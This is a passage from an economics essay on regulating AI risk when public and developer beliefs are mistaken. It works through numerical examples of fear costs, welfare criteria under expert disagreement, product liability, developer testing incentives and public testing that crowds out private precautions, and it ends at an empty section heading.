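The badge passes the test without preventing any harm, while the unnoticed repair fails even though it prevents 20 units of harm. The calculation is paternalist because it uses the experts' figure for H and counts fear only as something people experience. A populist regulator would also count the 150 units of harm that citizens believe the badge prevents, and would therefore value the badge at 180.

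People also lose out when they act on mistaken beliefs. Salanié and Treich show that a paternalist director may invest in cleaning Happyville's water because of how citizens respond to their own beliefs. Suppose that, unlike in Portney's story, residents could buy bottled water and each spent $300 a year on it. A treatment system that cost $200 a year per resident and persuaded them to drink from the tap would save each of them $100 a year, even if it prevented no cancers. Similarly, a hospital might refuse a useful AI tool because its staff overestimate the danger, and official testing could be worthwhile simply because it leads the hospital to use the tool.

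Costs of this kind can be very large. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but Slovic points out that it led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and less use of reactors around the world. He argues that a conventional risk analysis would miss these effects. This reasoning could be circular, however. If a government overreacts to an accident, the cost of the overreaction becomes a reason to spend more on preventing the next accident, when reacting more sensibly might be cheaper.

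The obvious objection to counting fear is that it rewards people who spread alarm. Suppose the company that sells the badge runs a campaign that doubles λ to 6. Perceived harm rises to 600 and the cost of fear to 120. A badge that halves perceived harm is now worth 60, so it passes the test by 35 instead of 5. But after the public buys it, the cost of fear only returns to 60, its level before the campaign, and the public has paid 25 for the badge. A regulator that looks only at the badge would approve it after every such campaign.

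Counting fear also seems to favour reassurance over protection. The badge reassures people only as long as they misunderstand it, and Slovic's research suggests that finding out could do lasting damage to their trust. He gave people 45 imaginary news events about nuclear power and found that bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. People who feel safe may also become less careful. If the badge led users to stop checking an AI model's work and expected harm rose by 10, the increase would outweigh the badge's net benefit of 5.

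But if regulators ignored fear altogether, people would keep suffering from fear that someone else had caused. It seems better to count fear but compare each measure with honest alternatives. If an explanation costing 10 reduced perceived harm from 300 to 200, the reduction would be worth 20 and the net benefit would be 10, twice that of the badge. Explanations don't always work, though. Slovic found that talking about a very unlikely danger tends to increase concern, even when most of what people hear is trustworthy reassurance.

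A regulator could also ask whether a measure would still reassure people who knew exactly what it did. Happyville's residents still want the treatment system after hearing what the assessors found, so it would pass this test. The badge would not, because nobody would feel safer after learning that it changes nothing.

By the same reasoning, a regulator who counts the relief that reassurance brings must also count the distress that warnings cause when people underestimate a risk. If λ is 0.5 and an accurate warning raises it to 1, perceived harm rises from 50 to 100 and the added fear does another 10 units of harm. The warning is then worthwhile only if the harm it leads people to prevent exceeds those 10 units plus the cost of issuing it.

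### When the experts disagree

All of this assumes that there is an expert estimate to use. Economists have developed ways to compare policies when nobody knows whose beliefs are right. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong explain theirs in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014) with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about a pillow's filling. Joe is 90 per cent sure that it is natural, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it isn't. They bet $100, but settling the bet means cutting the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35 (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100).

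The bet moves $100 from one man to the other and destroys a good pillow, so together they lose $50 whoever is right. Economists usually approve of a deal that everyone involved wants, and both men want this one. Brunnermeier and his co-authors call one option *belief-neutral superior* to another if it gives higher total expected welfare under each person's beliefs and under every weighted average of them. Leaving the pillow alone is belief-neutral superior to the bet. The criterion is paternalist, since it overrides what both men want, but a planner can apply it without knowing what is in the pillow.

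Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, take people's own wishes more seriously. Under their criterion, one option dominates another only if everyone affected prefers it on their own beliefs and would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. The pillow bet fails the test because no shared belief could make both men expect to win. But leaving the pillow alone doesn't dominate the bet either, because both men want to bet. A deal to fund a start-up can pass even if the investor is much less optimistic than the founder, provided that some shared estimate of the start-up's chances would make the deal attractive to both.

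Suppose a government is considering a rule that requires an outside test of every advanced AI model before release. The rule would cost 10 units, mostly through delay, and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of damage. Worried experts put the chance without the rule at 10 per cent, and sceptical experts put it at 0.2 per cent. If p is the chance without the rule, the rule's net benefit is 0.5 × 1,000 × p − 10, or 500p − 10. That is 40 on the worried estimate and −9 on the sceptical one. The rule breaks even at 2 per cent, between the two estimates. Neither adopting nor rejecting it is better on both estimates, so neither is belief-neutral superior.

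Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in a market when their criterion is inconclusive. That default is questionable for AI safety because it puts the whole burden of proof on the people who want a rule. If the rule were already in force, the same estimates wouldn't justify repealing it either.

The no-betting criterion gives no answer when both groups share the rule's cost, but it does if the worried group pays all of it. Suppose half of the citizens believe the worried experts and half believe the sceptics, and each half would bear half of the damage and half of the rule's cost of 10. The worried half expects a benefit of 25 for a cost of 5, while the sceptical half expects a benefit of 0.5 for the same cost and objects. If the worried half paid the full 10, it would still expect to gain 15, and the sceptics would expect to gain 0.5 at no cost, so both would want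 the rule. Both would also want it if everyone shared the worried estimate, so the rule passes the criterion.

It still isn't belief-neutral superior, because society as a whole loses 9 on the sceptical estimate. The two criteria differ on whether people may spend their own money on what could be a mistake. A government couldn't easily charge citizens according to their beliefs, because worried citizens would have a reason to pose as sceptics. Donors would come close to such an arrangement if they paid for outside testing and compensated developers for the delay.

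Gilboa and colleagues designed their criterion for voluntary trades, which they distinguish from decisions that a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants. For national decisions, they cite earlier work that supports averaging people's beliefs as well as their interests. An equally weighted average of 10 and 0.2 per cent is 5.1 per cent, which gives the rule a net benefit of 15.5. But the result depends on the weights and on the kind of average. The rule passes only if the worried experts get more than about 18 per cent of the weight. With equal weights, the geometric mean, which large values affect less, is about 1.4 per cent, and the rule fails.

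Disagreement among experts also strengthens the populist case. A citizen who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent is within the experts' range, so a regulator has no good grounds for calling the belief a mistake. The paternalist argument for overriding the citizen's belief depends on knowing that the belief is mistaken.

### What holds on any reasonable estimate

The regulator can make some decisions without choosing between experts. The testing rule prevents 1 unit of harm on the sceptical estimate and 50 on the worried one. Both estimates support adopting the rule if it costs less than 1 unit and rejecting it if it costs more than 50. The answer depends on whom the regulator believes only if the cost is between those two figures. If two tests give the same protection, the cheaper one is better whatever the risk.

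A regulator can sometimes redesign a rule so that the disagreement no longer matters. Suppose a quick screening of all new models costs 0.2 and identifies the 5 per cent that could cause a catastrophe. If only those models need the full test, its cost falls from 10 to 0.5. The whole scheme then costs 0.7 and prevents as much harm as before, so even the sceptics expect a net benefit of 0.3. This depends on the screening missing nothing important, and the experts may disagree about that too. Both groups could also be wrong about the risk. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion can miss losses when the truth lies outside the range of beliefs it covers, and they allow a planner to widen that range.

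People can also agree on the overall risk while each expects to be an exception. Slovic found this among young smokers, many of whom thought they were safe because they expected to quit in time. Fewer than half of those who predicted they would quit within five years did so. Brunnermeier and colleagues give a similar example, in which motorists know the average accident rate but believe that accidents happen to others. They use it to show how their criterion can support seat-belt laws.

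In an AI version, 100 similar businesses all use AI agents. They agree that five of them will each lose 1,000 this year, but each puts its own chance at 1 per cent. A precaution that costs each business 20 would prevent the loss. Each expects it to save only 10, so none takes it. Requiring all of them to take it would cost 2,000 and save 5,000. The regulator doesn't have to know which five would have suffered the loss, or overrule anyone's estimate of the total.

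This works only where people agree on the total. Insurers can count claims for ordinary mistakes by AI agents, so businesses may come to agree on how common those mistakes are. Insurers can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a regulator that wants to impose a costly rule to prevent one will have to decide whose estimate to believe.

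## How misperceived risk weakens private precautions

People decide how much precaution to take by comparing its cost with the harm they expect it to prevent. If C(x) is the cost of a precaution x, someone who bears all of the harm will choose x to make C(x) + λH(x, g) as small as possible. They will keep adding precaution until

marginal cost = λ × marginal harm avoided

A well-informed person has a λ of 1 and stops adding precautions at the right point. Someone who underestimates the risk stops too early, and someone who overestimates it goes on too long.

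Suppose a business uses an AI agent to pay its invoices and bears the full cost of the agent's mistakes. If nobody checks the payments, the expected harm is 100 a week. Each hour of checking costs 15 and halves the remaining expected harm. The table shows how much checking the business does at different values of λ, and how much worse off it is than it would be with accurate beliefs.

| λ | Hours of checking | Remaining harm | Loss from the mistaken belief |
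|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 87 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 43 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 27 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5 | 14 |

Halving λ reduces checking by one hour and doubles the remaining harm. A small mistake about the risk costs the business very little, because the last few minutes of checking are worth barely more than they cost, but a large mistake is expensive. In this example, underestimating the risk by a factor of four costs two and a half times as much as overestimating it by the same factor. That asymmetry depends on how quickly checking reduces harm, but small mistakes cost little whenever people can adjust a precaution gradually.

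Other precautions are all or nothing, like the safety device in the model by Pauly and colleagues. People buy such a precaution only if λ is greater than its cost divided by the harm it prevents. Householders will buy the flood barrier that costs 5 and saves 10 only if their λ is above 0.5, but a λ above 0.05 is enough for someone to buy a backup system that costs 5 and saves 100. Underestimation therefore mostly stops people from buying precautions whose benefits are only moderately larger than their costs.

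Large errors about risk can also leave most people's choices unchanged. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), Viscusi reported that Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 42 in 100, four to eight times the actual risk. Yet he estimated that smoking rates would rise by only about 8 per cent if people knew the true figure.

### Why users may check too little

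Users decide whether to check an AI model's work based on how much they think checking helps, and they may well underestimate that. Viscusi describes a tendency to underestimate differences between probabilities, so that an increase from a 4-in-10 to a 5-in-10 chance feels smaller than it is. Someone who does this will underestimate how much a precaution reduces a risk, even if they know roughly how large the risk is. Viscusi thinks this may explain why few people wore seat belts before the law required it, even though belts were easy to use and people already knew about them.

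Experience can also lead users to underestimate risk. The legal scholar Howard Latin argues that people who have used a product safely for a long time conclude that it carries no risk worth worrying about, and Geistfeld (1997) finds this persuasive in *Products Liability*, a review of the economics of the subject. If a model makes a serious error in one answer out of 100, a user who checks 50 answers has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none. Many who found none would decide that checking was a waste of time.

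But a user may be right to skip a check. In a study for the Environmental Protection Agency, Viscusi and a colleague found that people would pay 17 cents a bottle to avoid wearing rubber gloves while using drain opener. Viscusi calculates that the gloves are worth wearing only for someone who values avoiding a hand burn at $5,000 or more. Similarly, a chatbot's dinner suggestions may not be worth checking. To show that users check too little, researchers would need to know how often users check, how much time and effort a check takes, and how much harm it prevents.

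Kunreuther notes in *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events* that some firms have been reluctant to offer customers protection against unlikely events, or have put little effort into promoting it. A company that sells AI agents could be similarly reluctant to advertise an approval step that reminds customers of what might go wrong.

### How customers' beliefs reach developers

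Developers do much of the safety work on an AI model before anyone buys access to it, and customers' beliefs about risk also affect whether developers can charge for that work. Geistfeld explains this with a product's *full price*, the purchase price plus the harm the buyer can expect. Suppose a defect does each customer an expected 10 units of harm, and a developer can remove it at a cost of 6 per customer. One developer sells the repaired model for 106, and a rival sells the unrepaired model for 100. The true full prices are 106 and 110, so the repaired model is the better buy. But customers who perceive only half the risk (λ = 0.5) see full prices of 106 and 105, and they choose the rival. The first developer will lose its customers unless it stops making the repair, even if it knows exactly how dangerous the defect is.

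The economist Michael Spence derived the general result in 1977. In Geistfeld's summary, a competitive seller invests in safety until the last dollar it spends reduces the buyer's estimate of the expected harm by one dollar. This is the same condition as for private precaution, but with the customer's λ instead of the developer's. Customers who overestimate what a safety feature achieves will therefore get too much safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, note that Spence also found that making the seller pay for the harm corrects both errors in a competitive market.

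Customers' general beliefs about AI may matter less than whether they can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. If they can't, they won't pay more for additional safety work, and the developer has no commercial reason to do it. These customers act as if λ were close to zero, as the fatalist about AI does, so even a very frightened public could give developers little reason to compete on safety.

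In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected AI customers to have trouble judging how safe a product is. They compared AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate for themselves, and pointed out that a neural network's decisions are hard to explain. Users are also unlikely to pay extra to avoid failures they have never heard of, such as the data-handling failures that many people in Li and colleagues' study didn't know about.

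Markets reward safety that buyers can see. Viscusi reports that buyers paid more for safer cars, with the extra amount equivalent to $4 million for each death the cars could be expected to prevent. Buyers can also punish a seller severely. Sales of the painkiller Tylenol temporarily collapsed in the 1980s after someone put cyanide in some capsules, although the risk to any one buyer was small. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the fear of losing sales would often lead firms to improve safety even without legal liability to their customers.

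Not every buyer has to be an expert for this to work. Geistfeld observes that a seller may make its product safe for all buyers if enough of them are well informed, and that less informed buyers can also rely on brand names or buy advice. A bank that tests AI models carefully before choosing one might protect the developer's smaller customers, as long as the developer sells everyone the same model with the same safeguards.

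Reputation is much less effective against rare harms. Geistfeld gives the example of a product whose risk of injury is 2 in 10,000 when it should be 1 in 10,000. Buyers could take a very long time to discover this from experience, and the seller may lose by telling them. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extended Spence's model so that sellers could influence what buyers believe. They found that a seller whose customers think too highly of its product has no incentive to correct them, because it would have to pay for the correction and then cut its price or offer a better warranty to make the sale. Misleading advertising, however, could be profitable even under competition. They accept that concern for reputation and laws against deception, which their basic model leaves out, would make sellers more honest.

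### What market power changes

Daughety and Reinganum show that a monopolist and a competitive firm choose the same level of care when customers are well informed. Customers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay, so a monopolist that saves $1 by leaving out a feature that prevents $2 of harm loses $2 in revenue. It makes more money by selling a safe product at a high price. When customers underestimate the harm, both kinds of firm still choose the same level of care, but they provide safety only up to the benefit customers perceive.

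Customers who underestimate a product's dangers buy too much of it, while a monopolist's high price makes them buy too little, so the two errors partly cancel out. Polinsky and Rogerson (1982), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, study how this offset affects the choice between three legal rules. Under *strict liability*, the seller pays for all the harm its product does to customers. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. With *no liability*, customers bear the harm.

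Suppose that customers value an AI product at anything from 0 to 100, with one customer at each value. The product costs 30 to supply and does 36 units of harm to each customer. A safety feature that costs 10 reduces the harm to 20. Customers have a λ of 0.5. The net benefit in the table is the product's value to those who buy it, minus all costs and harm.

| Rule | Sales under competition | Net benefit | Sales under monopoly | Net benefit |
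|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 40 | 800 | 20 | 600 |
| Negligence | 50 | 750 | 25 | 688 |
| No liability | 52 | 416 | 26 | 546 |

Strict liability is best under competition because it leads to the right level of safety and the right number of sales. Under monopoly, negligence is better. The product is as safe as under strict liability, but customers ignore half of the remaining harm and buy 25 units instead of 20, which is closer to the ideal of 40. With no liability, the seller leaves out the safety feature because customers think it is worth only 8. Polinsky and Rogerson find that if market power is great enough, even no liability may be better than negligence. That would happen here if the feature prevented 11 units of harm instead of 16, because the net benefit under monopoly with no liability would then be 691.

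This is a poor reason to welcome public underestimation of AI risk, because additional sales may also harm people who aren't customers. If each sale did them 30 units of harm, the ideal number of sales would be 10, and the monopolist would sell too many under all three rules.

The result that monopolists and competitive firms provide equal safety also depends on customers being alike. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* examines how market power can make a firm's incentive to design safer products differ from society's. A firm that sets its own price has to consider the customer who is only just willing to buy. A hospital might pay 50 for a safeguard and a student only 5. If the developer charges everyone the same price and the student is only just willing to buy, adding the safeguard lets it raise that price by only 5 without losing the student.

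Daughety and Reinganum's model also assumes that the cost of safety rises in proportion to sales, but testing an AI model before release costs about the same however many people will use it. Suppose a test costs 1 million and prevents 3 units of harm per customer, and customers have a λ of 0.5. They would pay 1.5 each for the test, so a developer with 2 million customers could recover the cost. If those customers were split equally among four developers, none could recover it, although each test would prevent 1.5 million units of harm. In this respect, a concentrated market may be safer. Scheffman and Appelbaum also suggest that a monopoly may be more likely than a competitive market to correct buyers' mistakes in the long run. One plausible reason is that a competitive firm that teaches customers to value safety shares the benefit with its rivals.

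### Harm to people who aren't customers

A developer also does too little if other people bear part of the harm. Let β be the share of the harm that reaches the developer, either directly or because customers pay less for a dangerous product. The developer then adds precaution until

marginal cost = βλ × marginal harm avoided

If β is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the developer's incentive is 0.2 of what it should be. Correcting its belief alone raises this only to 0.4, and making it bear all the harm without correcting its belief raises it to 0.5. Suppose, as in the invoice example, that the expected harm is 100 and each week of testing costs 15 and halves the remaining harm. With an incentive of 0.2, the developer does no testing, and the harm stays at 100. Accurate beliefs alone would reduce the harm to 54, bearing the full harm alone would reduce it to 43, and both together would reduce it to 22.

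The single λ in this formula combines the beliefs of the developer and its customers. Suppose the developer would suffer 10 per cent of the harm, its customers 30 per cent and strangers 60 per cent, so that β is 0.4. If the developer's λ is 1 and the customers' is one third, the incentive is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.2. Informing the customers raises the incentive to 0.4. The other 0.6 is missing because strangers don't buy the product, so informing customers about their own risk can't restore it.

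Strangers would bear nearly all of the harm from some uses of AI. If a criminal uses a model to attack hospitals, the developer might suffer 2 per cent of the harm, its customers 3 per cent and strangers 95 per cent. With the same beliefs as before, informing customers would raise the developer's incentive from 0.03 to 0.05, while making it bear the strangers' losses instead would raise the incentive to 0.98. For this kind of harm, public misperception therefore weakens the developer's precautions much less than the externality does. Misperception still weakens hospitals' own precautions, because a hospital that underestimates the chance of an attack will spend too little on protecting its network.

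Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as an example of a technology that can harm people other than the buyer, since governments or companies could use it to invade privacy or suppress political speech. If a developer isn't liable for such misuse, safeguards may cost it more than they bring in. For this reason, Microsoft called for regulation of the technology.

Insurance can also turn customers' own losses into an externality. Geistfeld shows that fully insured buyers have no financial reason to pay for a safer product if their premium is the same whichever product they buy. A business fully insured against its AI agent's mistakes, on the same terms for every model, would therefore have no financial reason to pay for a safer model, even if it knew the risks perfectly.

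### What developers believe

Developers may know more than their customers about a model's risks and still underestimate them. They can test the model directly and see failures that customers never hear about, but a run of successful releases can make them overconfident. The space shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the loss of Challenger in 1986, and estimates of the chance of disaster per flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Those 24 flights could do little to settle which estimate was right, because even if the chance had been 1 in 100, a run of 24 without a disaster would have been 79 per cent likely.

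Competition can have the same effect on a developer's precautions as overconfidence. In the earlier testing example, each week costs 15 and the second week prevents 20 units of harm, so a developer that bears all the harm and has a λ of 1 tests for two weeks. If each week's delay also loses it 10 in sales to rivals, a week costs 25 and it tests for only one. A developer with no rivals and a λ of 0.5 would also stop after one week, because it would think the second week prevented only 10.

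A regulator that sees only how long each developer tests cannot tell whether a developer that tests too briefly is overconfident or under competitive pressure. Better information would lead an overconfident developer to test for longer, but it would not help one under pressure, which already knows the risk. That developer would test for longer if its rivals had to wait as well, because it would no longer lose sales to them. Askell and colleagues describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which companies might all prefer to be more careful but each fears being the only one to do so.

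They acknowledge that this depends on how much of an advantage being first is. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and a company that is far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they consider this unrealistic. Many people at AI companies care about how their products affect others, and a developer that gives weight to strangers' losses for that reason has a higher β than one would estimate from its accounts.

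## Whether underestimation justifies more public provision

When people take too little precaution because they underestimate a risk, a regulator deciding whether to provide more public protection has to weigh two opposing effects. Extra protection does more good when people have done little for themselves, just as the first week of testing prevents more harm than the third. But people may respond by doing even less, and the precautions they drop reduce the risk by more than they realise.

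The question matters most for rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insurance for advanced AI, notes that behavioural economists widely accept that people buy too little insurance against unlikely but severe losses. Some people underestimate how common the loss is, and others underestimate only their own chance of suffering it, but λ is below 1 in both cases.

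### The provision rule

Society's total cost is the harm that remains plus the cost of both kinds of precaution:

T = H(x, g) + C(x) + K(g)

Here K(g) is the cost of the public measure. The regulator is a paternalist who accepts the expert estimate. One more unit of g costs money, directly prevents some harm, and changes how much precaution people take themselves, usually reducing it.

The cut in private precaution lets some harm back in, but it also saves whatever the precaution cost. People add precaution until its marginal cost equals λ times the marginal harm it avoids. If the last unit prevents 20 units of harm and λ is 0.5, that unit must therefore have cost 10. Dropping it adds 20 units of harm and saves 10, so society loses 10. In general, society loses (1 − λ) × the marginal harm avoided by x for each unit that people drop. The best amount of g is the one at which

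marginal cost of g = marginal harm avoided directly + (1 − λ) × marginal harm avoided by x × change in x caused by g

The same result follows from calculus. The marginal effect of g on total cost is K′ + H_g + (H_x + C′)x′, where H_g and H_x are the marginal effects of g and x on harm, and x′ is the marginal effect of g on x. People choose x so that C′ = −λH_x. Substituting this into the expression and setting the expression to zero gives the rule.

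Suppose a state institute's next test of a model would directly prevent 20 units of harm but lead the developer to drop 0.3 of a unit of its own testing. Each unit of the developer's testing would also have prevented 20 units of harm. If λ is 0.5, the state's test is worth 20 − 0.5 × 20 × 0.3, or 17. If λ is 1, it is worth the full 20, however much testing the developer drops. In that case the developer is well informed and bears all the harm, so it tests until a little more testing would cost as much as the harm it prevents, and society loses nothing if it stops slightly earlier. Crowding out therefore reduces the value of public provision only when people were already doing too little.

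A populist regulator would follow a simpler rule, setting g so that its marginal cost equals λ times the marginal harm g directly avoids. The regulator shares the citizens' beliefs, so it thinks they have already chosen the right amount of precaution and sees no loss when they reduce it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's testing x and a state institute's testing g are interchangeable, and that s = x + g is the total. The expected harm is

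H = 100 − 20s + s²

which falls from 100 with no testing to zero when s is 10. The developer's testing costs 2x² and the institute's costs 2g². Both become more expensive at the margin as they grow, so it makes sense to divide the work. The units are arbitrary, and the developer bears all the harm for now.

If λ is 1, the institute should do 2.5 units of testing, and the developer will do another 2.5. The remaining harm is 25 and each side spends 12.5, for a total cost of 50.

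If λ is 0.5 and the institute still does 2.5, the developer does only 1.5 and the total cost rises to 53. The next unit of public testing would then prevent harm worth 12 instead of 10. But the developer cuts its own testing by 0.2 for each unit the institute adds, a loss to society of 0.5 × 12 × 0.2, or 1.2. The next unit of public testing is therefore worth 10.8 and costs 10, so the institute should do a little more. The table shows the total cost of four choices, based on the expert estimate.

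| Public testing when λ is 0.5 | Developer's testing | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67, the populist's choice | 1.67 | 44.4 | 55.56 |
| 2.50, no adjustment | 1.50 | 36.0 | 53.00 |
| 2.65, the optimum | 1.47 | 34.6 | 52.94 |
| 2.86, ignoring crowding out | 1.43 | 32.7 | 53.06 |

Underestimation justifies only 6 per cent more public provision here. A regulator raises provision by 14 per cent if it accounts for how little the developer is doing but overlooks that the developer will do even less in response. The remaining harm falls, so the policy looks successful, but the total cost is higher than if the regulator had made no adjustment.

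The developer's mistake adds 3 to the total cost, and even the best adjustment, raising g to 2.65, recovers only 0.06 of that. Public testing is an expensive substitute for the testing the developer leaves out. When the institute does 2.5 units and the developer 1.5, another unit would cost the institute 10 but the developer only 6. Anything that led the developer to do the cheaper work itself, such as accurate information or a corrective subsidy, could recover the whole 3. If λ were zero, the developer would do no testing, so public testing would have nothing to crowd out. The best g would then rise by a third, to 3.33, but would still recover only 11 per cent of the loss.

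The result also depends on how strongly the developer responds. If it cut back by more than a third of a unit for each unit the institute added, the next unit of g would be worth less than 10, and the institute should do less than 2.5. The developer could easily respond that strongly if the institute tested for only a few dangers and the developer took a pass as proof that the model was safe.

### Why overestimation can have the same effect

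Public testing can also be worth expanding slightly when the developer overestimates the risk, because it replaces some of the developer's excessive testing. Suppose λ is 1.5 and the institute does 2.5 units of testing. The developer does 3.2 units, so the next unit of public testing directly prevents harm at a rate of only 8.6. The developer's last unit of testing also prevented only 8.6, but it cost 12.9. For each unit the institute adds, the developer drops 0.43 of a unit of this wasteful testing, which saves society 1.8. The next unit of public testing is therefore worth 10.4, slightly more than its cost of 10, and the best g rises to 2.58.

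| λ | Direct benefit of the next unit of g | Effect of crowding out | Total | Best g for a paternalist | Best g for a populist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | −1.2 | 10.8 | 2.65 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 8.6 | +1.8 | 10.4 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 5 | +10 | 15 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

The middle three columns give the value of the next unit when g is 2.5. The populist's provision rises with λ, because a more frightened public wants more protection. The paternalist's provision is lowest when λ is 1 and rises as λ moves away from 1 in either direction. In this example, the paternalist provides the same amount of public testing whether a developer ignores the risk or exaggerates it fourfold.

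To see why, it helps to separate out the *loss from misjudged precaution*. This is the additional cost, for a given g, that arises because people don't choose the x they would choose with accurate beliefs. In the example it is

4(1 − λ)²(10 − g)² / 3(2 + λ)²

Because 1 − λ is squared, the loss is positive whether people underestimate or overestimate the risk. It shrinks as g rises towards 10, because more testing by the institute leaves less for the developer to get wrong. Public testing therefore has an additional benefit in both cases, and the adjustment to g is positive unless λ = 1.

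Total cost is what it would be if the public had accurate beliefs, plus the loss from misjudged precaution. At the level of public provision, g, that is best for a well-informed public, a small change in g barely changes the first part, so the regulator only has to consider the loss. It should provide more than that level if more provision reduces the loss, and less if more provision increases it.

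The direction of the mistake drops out of the calculation for small mistakes in general. Let m be the marginal harm avoided by private precaution when beliefs are accurate. Someone with a perception factor of λ stops where the marginal cost is λm, so the gap between cost and benefit is about (1 − λ)m. Their precaution is off by roughly that gap divided by r, where r measures how quickly the gap widens as x moves away from its best level. The loss is half the gap multiplied by the error in x, or

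loss ≈ (1 − λ)²m² / 2r

A public measure usually shrinks this loss if it lowers m, that is, if it makes the last unit of private precaution matter less. The approximation is rough for large mistakes. In the worked example, it gives a loss of 2.1 when λ is 0.5, but the exact loss is 3.

*Regulating an agent with different beliefs* (Salanié and Treich, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion in a general framework. In many situations, the change in policy depends on how far the agent's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether the agent overestimates or underestimates the risk. Salanié and Treich also identify the exact condition under which more distant beliefs always lead the regulator to do less. That condition doesn't hold in the testing example, where greater distance leads the regulator to do more. In both results, a regulator can't tell which way to adjust policy just by finding out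 which way the public is wrong.

Wasteful precautions are easy to miss because they do reduce harm. When λ is 1.5 and g is 2.5, the remaining harm is 18, compared with 25 for a well-informed developer. A regulator that measures only harm would think the developer's exaggerated fear was useful. But the developer spends 8 more on testing, and the total cost is 1.5 higher. *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, an editorial, describes a similar pattern in Pestow's COVID-19 model. Greater perceived risk reduced infections, but its effect on overall well-being was ambiguous, because prolonged efforts to avoid the disease could burden people more than the disease itself. That finding depends on how Pestow calibrated the model and measured well-being.

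Average beliefs can also mislead a regulator. If half of developers have a λ of 0.5 and half have a λ of 1.5, the average is 1, which suggests that no adjustment is needed, even though either group alone would justify more public testing.

### Cleaning safe water

Happyville is an extreme case of overestimation, in which the experts expect almost no harm and λ has no useful value. The provision rule still works if the marginal cost of private precaution replaces λ times the marginal harm it avoids, since people make the two equal. If the water is safe, neither public treatment nor private precaution prevents any harm. The rule then reduces to

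marginal cost of g = marginal cost of x × fall in x caused by g

The only benefit of treating the water is what residents save by dropping precautions they never needed. This is one possible explanation for Salanié and Treich's finding that even a paternalist director may treat the water.

In the earlier bottled-water version of the story, each resident spent $300 a year on bottles and stopped when the town built a treatment system that cost $200 per resident. But Portney's residents distrust all government officials, and someone who doesn't believe an official who says the water is safe may not believe one who says the treatment works. If half of them kept buying bottles, the town would spend $200 per resident to save an average of $150. The system is worthwhile only if the residents who stop account for more than two thirds of the spending on bottled water.

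The argument may be stronger for AI because one public test can replace many private ones. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay 300 for a private audit to check a model for a dangerous ability that specialists have looked for and not found. A public test that costs 100,000 would save more than it costs if 334 of them cancelled their audits as a result, even though it would make nobody safer.

The saving exists only if people are spending money or effort on precautions. If the residents of Happyville are frightened but keep drinking tap water, as in Portney's original story, a paternalist has no wasteful precautions to prevent. The only remaining benefit of treating the water would be relieving their fear.

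### Adding fear and externalities

Johansson-Stenman derives rules for public provision, taxes and information. In his framework, perceived risk matters because of fear and because it leads to what he calls second-best adjustments. According to the 2003 version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, these adjustments arise in markets where people choose for themselves between risky alternatives. The (1 − λ) term in the provision rule is one such adjustment.

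Fear fits into the rule quite easily. As before, let a be the distress caused by each unit of perceived harm, so that fear adds aλH to the total cost. People want relief from fear as well as protection from harm, so they choose their precautions as if the harm were (1 + a)λH. If they notice the public measure, the rule becomes

marginal cost of g = (1 + aλ) × marginal harm avoided directly + (1 − λ) × marginal harm avoided by x × change in x caused by g

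The direct benefit is larger because it now includes relief from fear. Fear affects the crowding-out term only by changing how strongly people respond, because they already took their own fear into account when choosing x.

Suppose a is 0.2 and the people choosing x in the testing example are individuals who can feel fear. The best level of public provision, g, is then 2.73 if they judge the risk accurately (λ = 1), 2.75 if they underestimate it (λ = 0.5) and 2.88 if they overestimate it (λ = 1.5). Counting fear raises the best g in all three cases, but most when people overestimate the risk, because they then have the most fear to relieve. Without fear, underestimation justified a larger increase in this example than overestimation did.

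An externality matters more for developers. If a developer bears only a share β of the harm, βλ replaces λ in the provision rule, so the result depends on how far βλ is from 1. If β is 0.4, the best g in the testing example changes as follows.

| λ | βλ | Best g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.59 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.50 |

Overestimation now justifies less public provision, because the developer's exaggerated fear partly makes up for its disregard of other people's losses. With a λ of 2.5, the two errors cancel out and the developer tests as much as it should. More fear would be a reason for more public testing only if λ were above 2.5. The symmetry between underestimation and overestimation therefore applies mainly to people who bear most of the harm themselves, such as a business whose AI agent might lose the business's money.

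When nearly all of the harm falls on strangers, the developer's beliefs hardly affect the best g. If β is 0.05, as it was for the developer and its customers in the hospital example, the best g is 3.23 when λ is 1 and 3.28 when λ is 0.5. A regulator could therefore decide to provide much more than 2.5 without knowing whether the developer underestimates the risk.

### When extra provision fails

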